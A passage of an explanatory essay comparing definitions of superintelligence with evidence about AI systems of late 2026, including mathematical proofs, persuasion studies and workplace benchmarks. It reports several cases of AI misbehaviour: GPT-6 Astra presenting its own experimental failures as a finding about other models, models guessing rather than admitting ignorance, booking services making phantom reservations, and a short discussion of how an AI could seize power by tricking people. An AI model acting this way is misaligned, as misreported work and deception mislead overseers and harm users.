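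Goldfeder and colleagues prefer this goal to AGI because they deny that human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but he is bad at chess compared with computers. Demis Hassabis has objected that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. They reply that real brains have little of each, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

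Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will beat generalists, so people should use separate AIs for tasks as different as predicting protein structures and folding laundry. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. But most possible problems have no pattern to learn, whereas real tasks share a lot of structure, so a model that learns to program may become better at physics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with related ones, but point out that training on many tasks at once can also make a model worse at some of them.

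Their goal is in one respect broader than Bostrom's, since it covers "any task humans can do" without exception. It concerns what a system can learn rather than what it can already do. Speed of learning is also an incomplete measure, because one system might reach amateur level at chess in an hour and never improve, while another might take a week and then beat everyone. A collection of specialists that could quickly learn anything would look much like a general superintelligence from the outside.

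| Form | Does it limit capability? | Does it limit autonomy? | Does it limit use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Only within each service | Yes | Yes, to bounded tasks |
| Domain-specific superintelligence | Only if the underlying model is narrow too | Not necessarily | Yes, to one field |
| Humanist superintelligence | Partly, in the longer description | Yes | Yes, to serving people |
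| Personal superintelligence | No | No | No, but individuals choose the goals |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | No | No | Only to useful tasks |

The limits also differ in how easy they are to remove. A program trained only on proteins cannot handle politics without extensive retraining. A company can lift a restriction on a general model's autonomy by changing its permissions, and it will be under pressure to do so if a competitor already has. Suleyman acknowledges that less safe forms of superintelligence may be able to develop faster.

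### High scores and poor cooperation

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of superintelligence that nobody is aiming for. A solipsistic superintelligence is extremely good at tasks that don't change while it works on them. Its developers have trained and tested it as if the world would not react to it.

In one example, three AI booking services in San Francisco compete for restaurant tables and learn to make phantom reservations. If there are 120 tables, and each service reserves 40 but fills only 25, every restaurant is fully booked while 45 tables are empty. Each service is still doing its job well. If one of them stopped making phantom reservations, its users would get fewer tables and its rivals would take the rest.

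The usual mathematics of training assumes that an action in a given situation leads to each possible result with a fixed probability. After a system's release, people, institutions and other programs change their behaviour in response to it, so those probabilities change too. Trivedi and colleagues argue that this may be a bigger problem for a more capable system, because the harder it exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change that pattern.

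Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a cleverer system could not predict these reactions, because no past data can show how people will respond to a system that has never existed, and because people also respond to the predictions themselves. This is a serious problem for a system that stops learning before its release, but less serious for one that keeps learning, since people also adjust to new rivals without fully predicting what those rivals will do.

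Genewein and colleagues reply that the Legg-Hutter score covers all computable tasks, including cooperative and changing ones, so in principle a system that maximised it would not be solipsistic. They agree that the problem is important in practice, because today's tests use mostly fixed tasks.

A system that could not deal with people who adapt to it would be weak in negotiation, politics and business, so it would be better to call it a narrow superintelligence, though a very broad one, than a full one. The restaurant example does not depend on this weakness, because each service could understand the situation perfectly and still make phantom bookings because it benefits from them. A deposit on every reservation would help more than a cleverer service. Trivedi and colleagues are therefore most convincing when they treat cooperation as a property of the whole arrangement, including its rules.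 Their stronger claim, that a superintelligence built with today's methods is unlikely to cooperate, is supported by argument but has not been tested directly.

### Is superiority in a few domains enough?

Bostrom's 2014 book lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI gain power: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving intelligence. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) argues that an intelligence explosion needs only the domains involved in improving intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement suggests that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be decisive.

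Benthall uses the narrower list to argue against an intelligence explosion. Improving intelligence requires better predictions, but a predictor can improve its calculations only until they are perfect and its speed only until it reaches the limits of its hardware. After that, it needs more data or better machines from the outside world. These limits are real, but Benthall does not show that AI systems are near them. A system can also gather data more efficiently, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it reached the same research results as human experts with less computing time.

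Morris and colleagues instead emphasise a system's floor, its general level of ability beneath the peaks. They doubt that a model with a very low floor could have much effect on society, however high its peaks. A cyberattack or biological attack, for example, usually requires reasoning, domain knowledge and planning together, so a system with one brilliant ability may still need people to do the rest.

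Suppose a project needs five skills and fails if any one of them fails. A system that succeeds 99% of the time at four of them and 20% of the time at the fifth completes about 19% of such projects. Perfecting the four strong skills raises the completion rate only to 20%, while improving the fifth to 99% raises it to 95%. The weakest necessary skill sets the limit in this case, and improving it can turn a mostly useless system into a reliable one almost at once. This may be why Morris and colleagues suspect that jagged systems will mainly assist workers, while smoother ones could replace them suddenly.

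But a person can supply the missing skill. If a human partner handles the fifth part and succeeds 90% of the time, the team completes 86% of the projects. Another AI model with different weaknesses could do the same, and *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) explores combining models' strengths in this way. However, the partners have to know when to hand work over. Gans cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

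The dispute is therefore largely about which skills a particular effect requires and who can provide them. AI research is the best candidate for an effect that needs only a few superhuman abilities, because AI companies employ people who can provide the other skills and will gladly do so. Relying on those people would slow the work down, as Genewein and colleagues expect of any tasks that still need humans, but would not stop it. A narrow system would find it much harder to seize power against human opposition, because it would have to find willing helpers, trick people into helping, or be good enough at everything the plan required.

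A system that is superintelligent only at AI research might not stay that narrow for long, since its owners could direct it to work on its own weaknesses. It might take longer to improve at skills that are slow to test, such as judging whom to trust.

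## Which definitions do the AI systems of late 2026 meet?

The leading AI systems of late 2026 have very uneven abilities. In November, one of Anthropic's models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The same month, Epoch AI gave six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, tasks from its own daily work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

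The AI systems of late 2026 have solved problems that whole research fields could not, but they are worse than a single employee at designing a clear graphic. This makes them almost the opposite of Solo, the imaginary system that outperforms every individual expert but does worse than whole research fields.

### A proof that one mathematician guided

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

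Volunteers checked the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code compiles and proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several independent programs checked the proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check of almost 1.5 million definitions and theorems that found no errors.

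Alpöge contributed a lot to the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his statement. He had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". Alpöge and Claude also built on an argument that OpenAI had announced six weeks earlier. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt.

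The proof therefore shows that a mathematician and an AI system together can do what no mathematician had managed alone. It is weaker evidence of what Claude can do by itself, since a less expert partner might have failed even with Claude's help. Alessandro Masullo had been working on a different proof without AI, but he says his 940-page draft is far from ready.

### Hundreds of open problems at once

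OpenAI's results are better evidence of what a system can do with little help. On 6 October the company released work on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many problems, even slightly improving on the best known approximations is extremely hard. One example is dividing the members of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum. The proof implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless a huge class of problems thought to be hard turns out to be easy.

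In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She said that it introduces a "completely new bizarre code", a redundant way of writing down a solution so that a checker needs to read only a few symbols. She suspects that a more natural proof exists.

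People had posed the problem and developed the field around it. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, almost every result came from one agent and one prompt. OpenAI published only ten of the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much mathematical guidance most of them contained (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

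According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and reported progress on 372, or 9%. It described about 234 of those (63%) as fully solved, or 6% of the total. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Computer-checked proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others.

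A 6% success rate is high for problems that nobody had solved before. No mathematician has ever solved 200 open problems across most areas of mathematics, let alone at three hours each. Even if a fair number of the unchecked proofs turn out to be wrong, this performance meets the definition of "narrow superintelligence" because it is far above that of the best humans in one domain.

### How far ahead is AI in mathematics?

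One measure of AI's lead over people is how long people would have needed to get the same results. A week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters expected one in about 2035. Their forecasts allowed for AI assistance, so people working without AI would presumably have taken longer.

On other problems the lead was probably smaller. Aaronson says many of his colleagues had been getting close to one of the quantum computing results. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result of their own while rumours of the AI proof were spreading.

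Even the Riemann proof does not show that AI meets DeepMind's standard for ASI in mathematics. The smallest group of experts in that definition would spend 100,000 person-years on a single problem. Humanity has probably spent less than that on the Riemann hypothesis. If 200 mathematicians had worked on nothing else since 1859, which is surely an overestimate, their work would total about 33,000 person-years.

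### Persuading people

AI systems have also overtaken skilled people at persuasion, which a computer cannot check the way it checks a proof. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The researchers set the goals and ran the experiments, and the debaters and canvassers competed against the AI rather than working with it.

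This is good evidence that superhuman ability extends beyond subjects with formal proofs. But a donation is quick and easy to count, so raising one still resembles the tasks that are easiest to train for, unlike holding a political coalition together for ten years.

### Where skilled people still do better

Epoch AI's test covers more ordinary work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

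The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised each of those pieces if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

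In the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Hong reports that two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

No model passed any task, but Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try. If Epoch drops each task once AI can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain.

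Epoch's employees are skilled professionals, and most adults would fail these tasks too. The test is therefore strong evidence that AI does not perform at expert level in every field, but it provides little evidence about whether AI has reached the level of the median adult.

Results on freelance work are similar and cover more occupations. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare AI's work with that of paid professionals on projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Claude Fable 5, an older model than those in Epoch's test, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the benchmark was released. Some of the improvement came from better software around the models.

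In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report a best score of 12% on a test of eleven valuable fields, including law, chip design and biology. This score is hard to interpret because they built the test to be difficult for the best models, and a low score does not show that a person would do better.

A good expert also knows when to say "I don't know". The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer a factual question correctly. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

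Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 out of 1,000 questions. One guesses on 59% of the remaining 400 and gives 236 wrong answers, so 28% of its answers are false. The other guesses on 4% and gives 16 wrong answers, so fewer than 3% of its answers are false. Although both know the same amount, the second is far more useful to someone who cannot check the answers. The range also suggests that frequent guessing comes from how companies train particular models rather than from an unavoidable weakness of AI.

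### What exam scores can and cannot show

Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. In early 2025 the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, although it could use tools, which may account for part of the rise. Nobody is an expert in all these subjects, so very few people, if any, could match that score. The result is good evidence that the model has broader expert knowledge than any individual.

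But the question writers already knew the exam's answers, so a perfect score would show only that a model knew as much as they did between them, not that it could discover something they did not know. A model would also lose marks for a correct answer wherever the answer key was wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. Other tests have problems too. In October 2026 Epoch AI had enough information to judge four benchmarks, and it rated three of them as flawed.

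Some tests also leave almost no room for higher scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest level of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench.

Benchmark results also do not reliably predict performance at work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on its office tasks. Open problems in mathematics avoid some of these difficulties, because a computer can confirm a proof that nobody knew beforehand.

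### Definitions against the evidence

| Definition or degree | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow superintelligence | Met | Proving theorems, as well as chess and Go |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, first test | Met, if "human" means a typical adult | Matching people across a broad range of tasks is enough |
| AGI at the level of the median human | Partly met | Better than most adults at many tasks, but weak at learning on the job |
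| Speed superintelligence | Partly met | Solves some old problems in hours, but cannot do everything a human mind can |
| Expert-level breadth | Partly met | At or above expert level in mathematics and persuasion, below it in design and much research |
| Quality superintelligence | Untestable so far | Some proofs look alien, but people have only begun to study them |
| Collective superintelligence | Not met | No known group of agents vastly outperforms large organisations across many fields |
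| "Human obsolescence" | Not met | Experts can still improve AI's work |
| Good, 1965 | Not met | Requires far surpassing everyone at every intellectual activity |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Not met | Professionals are still better in too many domains |
| DeepMind's ASI | Not met | Loses to single professionals at many tasks |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, second test | Untestable | Nobody could safely test whether a system can disempower humanity |

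Nobody can run DeepMind's comparison in full, but a system can clearly fail it. A model that does worse research than one Epoch employee would also do worse research than a well-coordinated group of 10,000 such people.

The verdict on Bostrom's definition assumes that "humans" includes specialists, as he probably intended. If it meant ordinary adults, failing at architecture or animation would not count against a model, because most adults cannot do those things either. Today's systems would then come much closer to meeting the definition, though they would still have to exceed people "greatly" in virtually all domains.

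Expert-level breadth is the weakest general form of superintelligence in the table, and it is where the evidence is changing fastest.

The Riemann proof will be good evidence of quality superintelligence only if mathematicians still cannot follow it after years of study. Within two days, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not prove them. A shortened version of the Lean proof followed on 25 November.

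### Has superintelligence already arrived?

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that in some sense ChatGPT was "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived", because hundreds of millions of people relied on it every day. Such wide use gives a system great influence but doesn't make it better than an expert at any particular job. Altman described humanity in the same essay as only close to building superintelligence.

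Chess programs have long qualified as "narrow superintelligence" for anyone who accepts the term. Sotos calls such programs savants, but would disagree only about the word.

The argument over AGI is also largely about what the term means. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Genewein and colleagues would not call models AGI until they are more general. Both views fit a model that can help with original research but still botch a routine task.

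People disagree more about what the Riemann proof implies. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the proof to a company's announcement that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, when weapons need about 90%. On this view, the systems are not yet the kind he fears most, but the same methods should make AI very good at anything that can be tested, including AI research.

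Williams takes that possibility seriously but also suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming, so AI could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Yudkowsky is right that the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than a problem chosen after AI had solved it, because people had named it in advance as a sign of dangerous AI. But they may have been wrong. A problem can be extremely hard without requiring the other abilities of the people who work on it. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also have general intelligence, but Deep Blue beat the world champion without it.

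This disagreement is about facts, so better definitions will not settle it. If Williams's second possibility is correct, AI should improve much more slowly at work that people have to grade by judgement. So far, it has improved quickly at such work. The best result on the Remote Labor Index has risen sixfold, and the best average in Epoch's test rose from 65% to 82% between October and November, if the two rounds are comparable. Hong and colleagues suspect that models have been gaining marks on the easier parts of each task, so the remaining failures may be harder to remove.
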